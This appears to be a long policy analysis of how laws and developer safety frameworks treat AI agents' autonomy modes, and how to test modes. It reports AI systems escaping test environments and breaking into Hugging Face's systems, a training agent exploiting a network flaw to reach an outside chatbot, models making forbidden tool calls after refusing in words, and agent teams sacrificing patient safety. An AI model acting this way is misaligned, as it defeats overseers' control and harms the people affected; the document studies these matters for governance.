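The Code of Practice is a voluntary guide to meeting these duties. Its safety chapter, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, applies to providers of models and not to AI systems. Under the chapter, providers should still consider the software that others may foreseeably build around the model. Its list of possible sources of risk includes the ability to operate autonomously, access to tools, interactions with other AI systems and the "level of human oversight". A provider that sells its own products must also monitor the model inside them. Modes therefore appear in the Code as one of many things that can make a model dangerous.

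The Code is less clear about what happens when a provider adds a mode. Each provider must report to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for these rules, on why the model's systemic risks are acceptable. It must update the report if new tools or uses in other systems materially undermine that explanation. If a deliberate change to the model prompts the update, the provider must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. Otherwise it has "a reasonable amount of time". An unattended mode might fall under this looser deadline, because a developer can add one by changing only the harness.

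### What model duties would do for the assistant

Fixing a fault in a model helps in every mode. In the earlier example, the assistant wrongly marked 10 of 200 applicants for rejection, and a careful recruiter caught 8 of those mistakes. If a better model made only 5 such mistakes and the recruiter caught the same share, wrongful rejections would fall from 10 to 5 in unattended mode and from 2 to 1 in approve mode. Other products that use the model would probably improve too. But switching from unattended mode to approve mode with a careful recruiter would help more than the better model alone, cutting wrongful rejections from 10 to 2 even with the old model.

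The Act's systemic-risk duties probably wouldn't require the better model anyway. The Code does mention discrimination, and a biased ranking used by thousands of employers could do widespread harm. But a much weaker model could also rank CVs unfairly, so the risk is hardly specific to the most advanced capabilities.

These duties are better suited to dangers that come from a model's own conduct. The Code requires providers to assess four risks in every case: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, large-scale cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control over a model. It also applies during development, so such duties could already have applied to the cybersecurity tests in which Claude models broke into real organisations.

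Gardhouse and colleagues also argue that it is more efficient and reliable for a model's developer to add one safeguard against the model reproducing sensitive training data than for every company building on the model to add its own. This argument doesn't extend to approval prompts, because the developer may not control the screen where they appear.

A provider could also move the assistant to a smaller model without systemic risk. The strictest model duties would then no longer apply, even though the unattended mode would still be L5 and the company's files would be just as easy to delete. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed it would cover only about 5 to 15 providers.

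Who made the model also affects who supervises the product. Under the European Commission's *Article 75*, which legislators amended in 2026, the AI Office alone usually supervises the provider of a system if the same company or group made both the system and its general-purpose model. If the assistant's provider licensed the model from an unrelated company, a national authority would normally supervise the provider instead. Two assistants with identical modes and tasks could therefore have different supervisors. A national authority would normally still supervise an employer using either assistant, so an investigation into an unattended mode might involve one authority for its design and another for its use.

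### Duties on the developer

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 put duties on the companies that develop frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose models. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) describes the three laws as very similar in scope and substance, except that Illinois requires audits. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) gives the deadlines for reporting incidents in California and New York.

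| Law | Takes effect | Annual revenue above which the main duties apply | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | $500 million | Publish and follow a safety framework, and report critical incidents within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | $500 million | Publish and follow a safety framework, and report critical incidents within 72 hours |
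| Illinois's SB 315 | 1 January 2027, with framework and audit duties from 2028 | $500 million | Publish and follow a safety framework, report critical incidents and undergo an independent audit every year |

The frameworks must explain how a developer manages catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. Some developers had already written similar documents voluntarily. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws amount to a national standard in practice, since developers will offer the same models in those states as elsewhere.

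The state laws depend on both the company and its models. They cover only large developers working on frontier models, and some duties attach to individual models. According to BillTrack50, a legislation tracker, the Illinois law requires a transparency report before a developer deploys a new or "substantially modified" frontier model. Adding an unattended mode to an unchanged model would probably not require a report. The developer's framework must also cover risks from using models internally, which a rule about products on sale would miss.

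In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue for overseeing the company rather than the model. Their sample trigger is spending more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development, whatever the resulting models are like. They don't commit to a particular set of duties, but the possibilities they list range from disclosure to the constant inspection that nuclear plants face.

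One objection to overseeing the model is that training computation is a poor guide to danger. OpenAI's small o1-mini model, released in September 2024, outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics, but it almost certainly fell below the threshold of 10^26 operations in SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed later that month. A training threshold also does not capture the improvement that can come from giving a model more computing power to work on an answer. But basing the trigger for oversight directly on dangerous behaviour would give developers a reason not to look for that behaviour.

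They object to rules about use because some dangerous traits arise in training, and users can neither detect nor fix them. Such rules can also burden a huge number of ordinary activities. Under HB 1709, a proposed Texas law, an employer might have needed an impact assessment just to advertise a job on social media, because the platform's algorithm affects who sees the ad. The EU's filter for minor tasks partly addresses this problem, although the EU's high-risk list includes targeting job advertisements.

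Their comparison with banking is more persuasive for products with several modes. A drugmaker's later actions rarely make a drug it has already shipped more dangerous, whereas a failure inside a bank can make a safe financial product risky overnight. AI products are more like financial products in this respect. When Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code, it changed how much autonomy Claude had in many users' sessions without selling them anything new.

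Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that developers could report regularly on new capabilities and dangerous tendencies, and disclose any major decision likely to bring a substantial gain in capability or a substantial added risk of severe harm. Nobody would have to decide whether an unattended mode was a new model, a modification or a setting, which avoids the arguments about definitions that take up so much of the EU Act. These disclosures still wouldn't cover every new mode, since letting an office assistant send rejection emails overnight would probably not count as a risk of severe harm.

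A company could try to escape a spending threshold by dividing its research among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat related companies as one, and that evasion would be obvious among so few developers. Dangerous capabilities may also spread to smaller companies, and Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they have no very good solution for systems behind the frontier.

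Smaller companies are already a problem for oversight of modes. The assistant's provider might be a 40-person software company that licenses a frontier model. The state laws would then cover the company that trained the model, but not the one that designed the approval prompts and decided how easy they are to switch off. In the PocketOS case, a law of this kind could have covered Anthropic, whose model Cursor's agent was running, but other companies controlled the stray access token and Railway's instant deletions.

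The existing laws also let developers set much of the standard themselves. ARI, an American advocacy group, points out that no law yet requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risks. An auditor in Illinois could confirm that a company follows its framework even if the framework barely covers unattended use. A proposed self-regulatory organisation, an industry body whose rules would legally bind every frontier developer, might change this. Lawfare, a legal publication, reports that the US executive branch is considering one, though critics worry that the industry would capture it.

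### Risks that arise in deployment

Gardhouse and colleagues criticise the EU Act for relying on "artifacts", meaning separate models and systems whose risks can be assessed in advance. An agent's risks depend on its surroundings, tools and permissions, which can change after release without changing how the Act classifies it. They say the California and New York laws avoid part of this problem but, by focusing on large developers, may leave out capable agents from smaller ones.

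Their opening example is an experiment in which Anthropic had Claude run a small office vending machine. The first version lost money. A later one, with better models and a second AI agent as its "CEO", did much better in Anthropic's offices. At the *Wall Street Journal*'s headquarters, the same system lost over $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. The system and the job were the same, but its users were different. This is a single case and the sums were trivial, but it counts against the idea that a good result for a model, or even a whole product, will hold at the next workplace.

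Gardhouse and colleagues also describe a "many-hands problem", in which no single party knows enough about an agent, or controls enough of it, to manage the risk. The model's developer knows how the model behaves, the provider designs the modes, and the employer chooses the tasks and permissions. Companies that supply an agent's tools often have no role under the Act except through contracts, and Railway was in a similar position in the PocketOS incident. Making either the model's developer or the largest company responsible for everything would be simpler, but it wouldn't give that company control over the others' settings.

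Their third complaint is that the Act relies mainly on pre-release reports and periodic updates. For the most capable models, the Code generally requires a new report at least every six months, and sooner if something important changes, but a recruiter can switch modes in a second. Gardhouse and colleagues would prefer regulators to continuously monitor how agents behave in practice, but they doubt that the AI Office has the capacity. In late 2025 it had about 125 staff for all its work, while the evaluator METR had 30 people working almost entirely on the risks of agents. Continuous monitoring would also reduce privacy, because it could mean reading the applications the assistant handles.

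They recommend that regulators look beyond the model to the tools, permissions and interfaces around it, and make more use of existing contract, liability and financial law. They leave the details to future work. For the workplace assistant, this could mean regulating both the assistant and access to the hiring system. A hiring system that required a recruiter's login to reject an applicant would protect applicants from any agent, including one built on a small model by a small company.

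### Using model, company and use duties together

Duties on models and companies don't have to replace duties on use. The European Commission confirms that the Act's rules for models and its rules for systems both apply to agents. Ball and Ramakrishnan want less emphasis on use, but accept that some regulation of it may be justified. Their proposal doesn't deal with narrow AI systems such as those that process insurance claims.

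The next table assumes that one large company trained the assistant's frontier model, designed its modes and sells the assistant for use in hiring. It treats the EU's high-risk rules as if they already applied.

| Problem | EU duties on the model | State duties on the developer | EU duties on high-risk use |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model resists orders to stop, in every mode | Yes, if this points to a loss of control | Yes, if it could contribute to a catastrophe | Yes, because people must be able to stop the system |
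| An update makes unattended mode the default | Only if it affects systemic risk | Only if it affects catastrophic risk | Yes, because oversight must suit the system's autonomy |
| A recruiter approves rankings without reading them | Unlikely | Unlikely | Yes |
| The assistant deletes the only copy of a contract overnight | Unlikely | Unlikely | Only indirectly, because the same product is sold for hiring |

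The combination works best for faults in the model that also affect hiring, because several authorities could then have reason to investigate them. It helps little with the lost contract. If the provider had properly excluded hiring, that deletion would probably fall outside all three sets of duties, even though it happened in the assistant's most autonomous mode.

The layers also have to share information. Suppose a national authority suspects that the assistant rejects applicants because of a fault in another company's model, but can't get the information it needs from that company. Under Article 75, the authority can ask the AI Office, which must respond within 30 days with whatever information it considers relevant. An assistant in unattended mode could reject many people in that time, so the authority or the employer may have to suspend the mode before anyone knows whether the model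 caused the rejections.

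## At what unit do AI developers apply their safety policies?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had each written a safety framework before any American state required one. All three frameworks deal mainly with models and their most dangerous capabilities. The companies also forbid certain tasks in their terms of use, and their coding agents can stop for approval before certain actions.

### What triggers the three frameworks

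OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of capability that could lead to severe harm: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up AI research. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before deploying a model that reaches High, and also during development if the model reaches Critical.

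A wider range of events can prompt an assessment, including each new frontier model that OpenAI plans to release and an agent that substantially advances what AI can do. A significant change in how OpenAI deploys an existing model, such as a major new feature, can also prompt one if the earlier assessment no longer fits. A new unattended mode could therefore prompt an assessment even if the model stayed the same. But the assessors would look for the three tracked capabilities, and sending rejection emails overnight requires none of them. OpenAI treats long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions towards a goal, as a research topic and sets no thresholds for it.

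This framework may not last much longer. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reported in August that OpenAI no longer thought the framework suited the systems it was building. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a replacement, and was still using the same categories and levels in November.

In May 2026, OpenAI introduced a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices meet legal requirements in California and the EU. According to OpenAI (2026), it relies on the computing thresholds in those laws, whereas the Preparedness Framework doesn't. The Preparedness Framework could therefore cover a small but capable model that the Frontier Governance Framework doesn't.

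Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), now at version 3.1, similarly identifies capability levels at which a frontier model could pose severe risks without extra mitigations. The company's overview page, Google DeepMind's *The Frontier Safety Framework*, commits Google to checking for these levels throughout a model's life and having mitigation plans ready. A commentary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the new version's higher security standard but objects that Google still relies on its own judgement, with little outside accountability.

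Google (2026) describes launch reviews for both frontier models and the applications built on them, with a forum at Google DeepMind approving the models. If Google sold the workplace assistant, it could therefore examine the unattended mode in the application's review, even if the underlying model had already passed its own.

Anthropic's policy used to work much like OpenAI's. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, explains that the first version matched each capability level with a set of required safeguards, called an AI Safety Level. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the safeguards in place in time.

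Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. It now publishes Risk Reports that estimate the risk across all its deployed models, updates on individual models between reports, and a "roadmap" of detailed safety goals (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, in effect since 8 July, keeps this structure and puts its notes on AI Safety Levels in an appendix. It still includes capability thresholds, such as one for AI that compresses two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one.

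A report on all deployed models could in principle account for modes better than a threshold for each model can, because the total risk depends on how people use the models. If half of Claude's users moved to an unattended mode, the next report could reflect that even if Anthropic had released nothing new. But the reports concern catastrophic risks, so they still wouldn't cover the job applicants.

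Capability thresholds also depend on developers knowing what their models can do. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. In July 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model got out of a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Constantin reports that OpenAI wasn't monitoring the model because it had underestimated the model's capabilities.

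OpenAI now requires close monitoring of reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, for all models at least as capable as its Sol model. Since 7 August it has also monitored all use of its stronger Astra model with tools, which takes about 20% extra computing. The Astra rule applies to a model combined with tools, so it is closer to a rule about modes than any threshold listed in the Preparedness Framework.

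### Reviews between research, staff use and release

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides the handling of a model into three stages, which are research, internal deployment and external deployment. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that both the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage.

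| Stage | Who uses the model, and where | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers, in isolated environments | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Staff, for real work outside isolation | The model's own training to behave as intended, automatic classifiers and monitoring |
| External deployment | The public and other organisations | The same training and classifiers, plus investigations after the fact |

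The move to staff use is the most interesting stage for a product with several modes. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report from 日本時事新聞, explains that the model gains access to the internet and to the company's Slack messages, source code and internal infrastructure. OpenAI regards this as a major change in risk. Before allowing it, the company tests whether the model tries to get round security restrictions and whether monitors can detect bad behaviour. Some tests replay records of staff's work with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

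OpenAI requires a new decision at this review even if the model is identical, because what the model can reach and how closely people confine it have changed. The same reasoning would support a review before the workplace assistant gains an unattended mode. But the three stages end with release, so none of them covers a provider that adds the mode a year later.

Research can also be, in effect, the most autonomous stage, so autonomy doesn't always increase from one stage to the next. One of OpenAI's reasons for tight control during research is that researchers sometimes use bigger set-ups than any customer would. They had 10,000 agents work together on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. Another is that models take huge numbers of actions in training without a person looking at each one.

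OpenAI also wants checks on individual training runs within the research stage. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases a goal and concedes that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

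The reviews seem to affect releases. OpenAI held back some models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. The monitoring had mixed results on 20 September, when an agent in training used a flaw in its network settings to send questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that monitors flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began checking 3 minutes later, but the work stopped only after two and a half hours. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

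OpenAI says it can now halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop, and that it stops a job automatically if monitors detect that the model has reached the internet. The automatic stop probably matters more, because the 35 seconds begin only once someone gives the order. OpenAI also runs the reviews. An internal safety group may check the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. EconoTimes reports that California sued the company in November over at least 80 incidents in which its agents escaped testing environments.

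### Was the mode judged riskier, or the model?

In two decisions from 2025, a developer appears to have judged a single mode dangerous. That July, OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, which users turned on from a menu in ChatGPT. It could operate a browser, run code and access a user's connected accounts. In its system card, OpenAI treated the launch as High for biological and chemical risk. It had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it applied the safeguards as a precaution.

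The agent ran on a newly trained model, so the rating could have been due to the model, the tools or both. The model was probably the main reason, because in August 2025 OpenAI gave the same precautionary rating to the reasoning model in GPT-5, which people used in ordinary chat. A chat model would have been unlikely to get that rating if the first one had been based mainly on the agent's power to act.

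OpenAI dealt with the agent's autonomy separately. The agent asked for confirmation before consequential steps such as a purchase, required the user to watch during certain sensitive tasks such as sending email, and refused some tasks, including bank transfers. The biological safeguards would have been useful even if the agent could only talk, but the confirmation prompts would not. OpenAI therefore made two judgements for a single launch, one about the model's knowledge and one about what the mode allowed it to do.

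In August 2025 Google published a separate model card for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a setting in the Gemini app that explored several lines of reasoning in parallel before answering. Google reported that Deep Think had reached an early-warning threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. This threshold is lower than the critical level and is meant to prompt further assessment and precautions.

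Deep Think did get its own assessment, but for its capability. It is a mode only in the everyday sense, because it changed how long the AI worked on an answer, not when a person had to approve anything. A user who read the answer and decided what to do next was still at L1. A developer would have skipped Deep Think if it assessed only its more autonomous modes, and might have missed what the extra computation added if it assessed only the base model.

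OpenAI's newer ratings apply more clearly to models. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity, making it the first model with that rating. Given suitable tools, Astra can find unknown security holes in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them "without a person guiding each step". As in the EU's criteria for systemic risk, autonomy here is a capability of the model, so the rating stays the same when someone asks Astra to proofread a letter.

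OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers two models. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026), both are rated Critical for cybersecurity and High for biological and chemical capabilities, but only Astra is rated High for self-improvement. If a product let people choose between them, its self-improvement rating would depend on the model chosen, even if every approval prompt stayed in place.

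The newer cards still include modes as test conditions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has sections on how the model behaves as an agent, whether it respects an automatic reviewer of its actions, and how often it might misbehave in simulated Codex work. In 2025, ChatGPT agent had its own card, which was already rare for an agent. Putting everything in the model's card avoids repetition when many products run on the same model, but an employer thinking of buying the workplace assistant could read the whole card and learn nothing about how the assistant's unattended mode handles a failed approval or a full inbox.

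### Rules about tasks and actions

Developers address hiring in separate documents called usage policies, which are terms that customers accept. These restrict what people may do with a model, whatever its capability rating. OpenAI's policy, as revised in October 2025, forbids customers from automating high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas, including employment, without human review. Google's policy on prohibited uses has a similar rule for automated decisions that seriously harm people's rights.

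These rules depend on both the task and a feature of the mode. OpenAI's wording allows a recruiter to have the assistant suggest a ranking in chat, and to use approve mode if the recruiter really reviews the decisions. It forbids letting the assistant reject applicants unattended, but allows letting it tidy a folder unattended, because that isn't a high-stakes decision about anyone. Neither the capability frameworks nor the EU's classification rules make this distinction.

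Anthropic's usage policy lists CV screening as a high-risk use and requires a qualified professional to review the output before anyone acts on it. But in 2025 the company clarified that its requirements for high-risk uses apply when the output reaches consumers, not when one business supplies another. An assistant that ranks applicants for an employer's recruiters could plausibly fall outside these requirements, although the ranking affects the applicants just as much as if they had seen it.

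A usage policy is also only a contract, so the unattended mode will keep sending rejections after the employer accepts the terms unless someone has built the software to stop. OpenAI investigates customers after release and can connect evidence from several accounts. 日本時事新聞 reports that these investigations look for cyberattacks, biological weapons work, attempts to copy its models, and misbehaviour by the models themselves. Careless hiring isn't on that list, so an employer that broke the rule might well go unnoticed.

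Coding agents' permission modes, by contrast, are part of the software, so they can block an action before it happens, but they depend little on what the work is for. Some of Claude Code's modes ask the user for approval or leave that decision to another AI. Another mode never asks and refuses anything the user hasn't allowed in advance. An agent in this mode can run overnight unattended, which would put it high on the L1 to L5 scale, yet it may be able to do less than an agent that asks about everything.

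Codex has separate settings for what the agent can access and when it must ask the user for approval. These correspond roughly to agency and autonomy, which Feng and colleagues distinguish. The access setting can limit the agent to reading files, let it change files in its working folder, or give it use of the whole computer. An agent with full access can wipe a disk after one careless approval, whereas a read-only agent might produce nothing worse than a bad report even if it never asks for approval.

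OpenAI normally requires its own staff to use Codex with Auto-Review, which checks actions that might be dangerous and refers them to the user. Customers have been able to choose a setting with no approvals or isolation. The difference is partly understandable, since staff work with OpenAI's own code and secrets, but it lets a company with far less experience of the model run it with fewer checks than its developer does.

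These controls would do little to protect job applicants. If a recruiter asked a coding agent to score 200 CVs and save the results, the permission system would register some file reads and one file write. Under a cautious setting, the recruiter might have to approve the new spreadsheet, but would not be prompted to review the 150 applicants ranked lowest in it.

### Do the layers cover the workplace assistant?

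Suppose the assistant runs on one of OpenAI's frontier models. The following table shows how each unit used in OpenAI's safety policies would apply to the assistant's unattended mode.

| Unit | OpenAI's rule or practice | Effect on the unattended mode |
|---|---|---|
| Training run | Safety documents before a frontier run continues (a goal, with early guidelines) | Could catch dangerous behaviour before any product exists |
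| Model | Stronger safeguards at High or Critical | The same safeguards as in chat |
| Stage of use | Safety reviews before staff use and before release | No new review when a customer switches modes |
| Task | No high-stakes decisions without human review | Forbids unattended rejections but allows unattended filing |
| Action | Auto-Review of risky steps in Codex | Could stop a deletion, if the assistant had a similar reviewer |

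OpenAI also limits some services by user, giving its strongest cybersecurity and biology tools only to experts it has vetted. This restriction is not relevant to an office assistant.

The layers work well against someone trying to misuse the assistant to build a weapon, which is what the developers designed them for. The model's safeguards would apply in all three modes, and investigators could look at the account afterwards. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* (Duan, Kara and colleagues, 2026) sorts the main practices into changes to the model (such as filtering its training data), controls on deployment (such as monitoring and restricting access), and evaluations before release. None of these depends much on whether a recruiter or a timer started the job.

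The usage policy is the only layer that directly addresses unattended rejections, and it depends more on the customer's honesty than any other layer. A provider can enforce the policy by making the assistant refuse to send rejections unless a recruiter has opened each application, but OpenAI's terms don't specify how much review is enough.

The deleted contract is a bigger gap. Tidying files isn't a sensitive task, deleting one doesn't require dangerous capabilities, and the model passed its release review long ago, so the only remaining safeguard is a check on the action itself. If a small software company built the assistant on OpenAI's model, Auto-Review in Codex wouldn't protect the assistant's users, and the company would have to provide its own reviewer, a backup or a delay before permanent deletion. OpenAI could require some protection of this kind from companies selling products that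 have unattended access to customers' files. Its usage policy already sets a similar condition for decisions about people, and a rule for irreversible actions wouldn't require OpenAI to rate every mode of every product built on its models.

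## Can a test of one mode stand for the others?

The number of tests a developer needs to rate every mode of every product grows quickly. Suppose a product has 4 modes, 3 permission settings and 50 types of task (invented numbers). Testing every combination would take 4 × 3 × 50 = 600 tests. Testing only the most autonomous mode with the widest permissions would take 50, one for each type of task.

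Testing even 50 combinations takes many runs, because an AI model can behave differently each time it does the same job. If the chance of serious damage in any run is p, the chance of n clean runs is (1 − p)^n. A tester who wants 95% confidence that the damage rate is below 1% therefore needs about 300 clean runs, since 0.99^300 is roughly 0.05. Twenty clean runs rule out only rates above about 14% at the same confidence. At 300 runs each, 50 combinations take 15,000 runs and 600 take 180,000.

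The number of runs multiplies in the same way in real experiments. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, planned 2,916 runs for each of six models by combining six fields of work, nine scenarios, three versions of the model's standing instructions, two phrasings of the request, three monitoring arrangements and three repetitions. Longer jobs take far more time and computation per run. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, estimate that a single pass through 74 scenarios, with several arrangements of agents, takes about 370 hours if the runs are done one after another. It also uses 5.4 billion tokens, the small pieces of text that a model processes.

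### When the most autonomous mode is not the riskiest

Testing only the top setting assumes that risk never falls as autonomy or permissions increase. If this is true for every task, a pass at that setting covers the other 550 combinations. A fail is less useful because chat mode might still have passed, so the provider would have to hold back the whole product or test the other modes. The highest-mode rule for labels only requires ranking modes by autonomy, but this shortcut also requires risk to follow that ranking.

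A test of a model's most capable mode can reasonably stand for the others when it measures what the model can do. The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* recommends testing models at the upper limit of their abilities, which better prompts and outside tools can raise, so that evaluators don't underestimate them. An assistant with email and web search can generally do whatever it could do without them, because it doesn't have to use them. But the most capable mode may not be the one in which the model behaves worst or people are least likely to catch its mistakes.

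Some harms require no action by the AI beyond answering. A chat answer that helps someone make a biological weapon is dangerous as soon as that person reads it, and approval prompts make no difference. Chat could be the riskier mode, because a user who gets a refusal can rephrase the question 20 times, whereas an unattended job may start from one instruction. Manipulation also depends on conversation, which an assistant tidying files overnight doesn't have. The EU's Code of Practice, in the copy published by the Future of Life Institute, notes that models may manipulate people particularly through interactions with many turns.

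A tester who focuses on actions can miss these harms. *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested five fairly small models on matching harmful requests with and without tools. Command R 7B didn't refuse 33% of the requests in chat, but made an unsafe tool call in only 11% of the matching cases with tools. Two other models showed the same pattern. This doesn't prove that chat was riskier, because the two percentages measure different things and an answer that isn't a refusal may still be harmless. But a test that counted only unsafe tool calls would have missed any harm in the chat answers.

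The assumption also fails when people rely on advice they don't check. In the earlier example, the workplace assistant wrongly marked 10 of 200 job applicants for rejection. Suppose a hurried recruiter in chat mode catches 1 of these mistakes. In unattended mode, the company knows nobody is reading along, so it delays the emails for a day and has someone review the borderline cases, which catches 6. Chat mode then leads to 9 wrongful rejections and unattended mode to 4.

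These numbers are invented, but something similar happened in Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, where auto mode blocked far more dangerous commands than people did. People may also misunderstand when they have to take over from an agent, as some participants did in a 2026 study by Shome and colleagues that Lassiter and Bent describe. An automated test of the unattended mode can't measure any of this, because no person takes part in it.

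### The same model with different tools and scaffolds

A chat test is an even worse substitute for a test of the top mode than the reverse. Gupta and colleagues counted how often requests that each model had refused in chat had a matching request that led to an unsafe tool call. The rate ranged from 10% for Command R 7B to 52% for Qwen3-14B. Adding safety reminders to the instructions cut Gemma 3 27B's rate from 25% to 3%, but it cut Qwen3-14B's only from 63% to 39%.

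The comparison is imperfect because the requests with tools named specific tools and the chat versions didn't. The models are also small and well behind the frontier. Cartagena and Teixeira found a similar problem in larger models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. All six models they tested sometimes refused a request in words but still made the forbidden tool call. This happened 219 times even when the instructions told the models to check that each action was authorised.

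Changing the wording of those instructions from the most cautious version to the most encouraging shifted the share of runs without a forbidden call by 21 percentage points for the least affected model and 57 for the most affected. A provider could therefore make a tested mode much less safe by rewriting a paragraph that users never see.

In their tests, the models attempted forbidden calls about as often when software blocked those calls as when nothing did. If this holds for other products, a tester can save work by measuring once how often the model tries something forbidden, and separately checking that each mode's block works. It may not hold on long jobs, where a model that has been blocked several times has more opportunity to look for a way around the block.

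Scaffolding, the software that organises a model's steps and tools, has less predictable effects. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six models on four safety benchmarks, first directly and then inside three scaffolds, and scored 60,112 answers in total. One scaffold let the model reason in steps and use simple tools, and another added a second copy of the model as a critic. Each lowered the average share of safe answers by 0.8 percentage points, within the 2-point margin that Gringras had set in advance as too small to matter.

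The third scaffold split each question into parts, gave them to separate copies of the model and combined the answers. It lowered the average score by 7.3 points, but the effect varied widely between models. On a test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, Claude Opus 4.6 did 16.8 points worse in this scaffold and Llama 4 did 18.8 points better. A tester who had tried only Llama 4 would have concluded that splitting up the work made models safer.

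Some of the 7.3-point drop came from the test itself. The scaffold usually removed the multiple-choice options before the copies saw the question, and Gringras found that changing the answer format could shift scores by about 5 to 20 points without any scaffold. The only tools were a calculator, a text search and a scratchpad, so the experiment is weak evidence about agents that send email or delete files. Gringras concludes that each configuration needs its own test. The two near-zero averages suggest to me that a short check would often be enough if it covers the particular model and task.

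### One agent or a team

An unattended mode may also divide a job among several agents, where chat mode uses one. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of this on five Claude models. The models had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Either a single agent did all the work, or a project-manager agent split it among eight coding agents that ran on the same model.

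The agents had two goals that they couldn't meet together: to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and to keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. Of the 100 patients in the test set, 28 had sepsis, so the agents had to treat at least 27 of them to meet the first goal. Even if they discharged everyone else, the average cost would be $1,445. The researchers wanted to see which goal the agents would sacrifice.

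Teams sacrificed safety more often than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's programs than for the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, recommending popular news articles while avoiding misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A tester could not have predicted the gap on one task from the gap on the other.

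Both arrangements worked without a person, so both would probably count as L5. But they behaved differently, so a test of one L5 arrangement can't automatically stand for another.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each agent looks after its own part and none checks the whole. Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, notice that it missed patients, or try to fix it. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap on the sepsis task, but they explained the gap on the news task less well. Having agents review one another's work didn't reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to put one agent in charge of safety and have the manager write a safety document for everyone.

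The experiment used only Claude models and forced a choice that many office jobs don't involve. The teams' programs were also cheaper to run, so the gap partly reflects different priorities rather than poor work. However, nobody had told the teams to give patients less weight than the single agent did.

Paliskara and colleagues compared one agent coordinating for a group of people with a team in which each person had their own agent. They usually ran each of 77 scenarios 20 times per arrangement. In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers shared a limited computing budget. With Claude Opus 5, the coordinator achieved 64% of the best possible result, a team whose agents could message one another achieved 30%, and a team without messages achieved 7%.

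In a fully booked medical clinic, messaging had the opposite effect on the same model. In 81.0% of cases without direct messages and 69.5% with them, Opus 5 teams found a timely appointment for the urgent patient and a new one for the patient they displaced. Agents without direct messages could still share information through patients' notes. A tester who always chose the widest permissions would have tested the worse-performing setting in the clinic but not in the computing lab.

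The coordinator's advantage comes partly from seeing everyone's requests in one place, so the number of agents doesn't fully explain these results. They also depend on details that a provider can fix. Stricter booking instructions raised the Opus 5 clinic teams from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3%. A provider may therefore have reason to respond to a bad test result by changing the instructions instead of removing a mode, but the good result holds only while those instructions stay in place.

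Testing agents separately might not reveal problems that arise when they act as a group. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes groups of nine agents choosing between two services that could complete eight jobs in total. In two of the models, agents chose each service at nearly the same rate whether the whole group saw one random number or each agent saw its own. But the groups' results differed markedly, because agents with a shared number tended to crowd into the same service.

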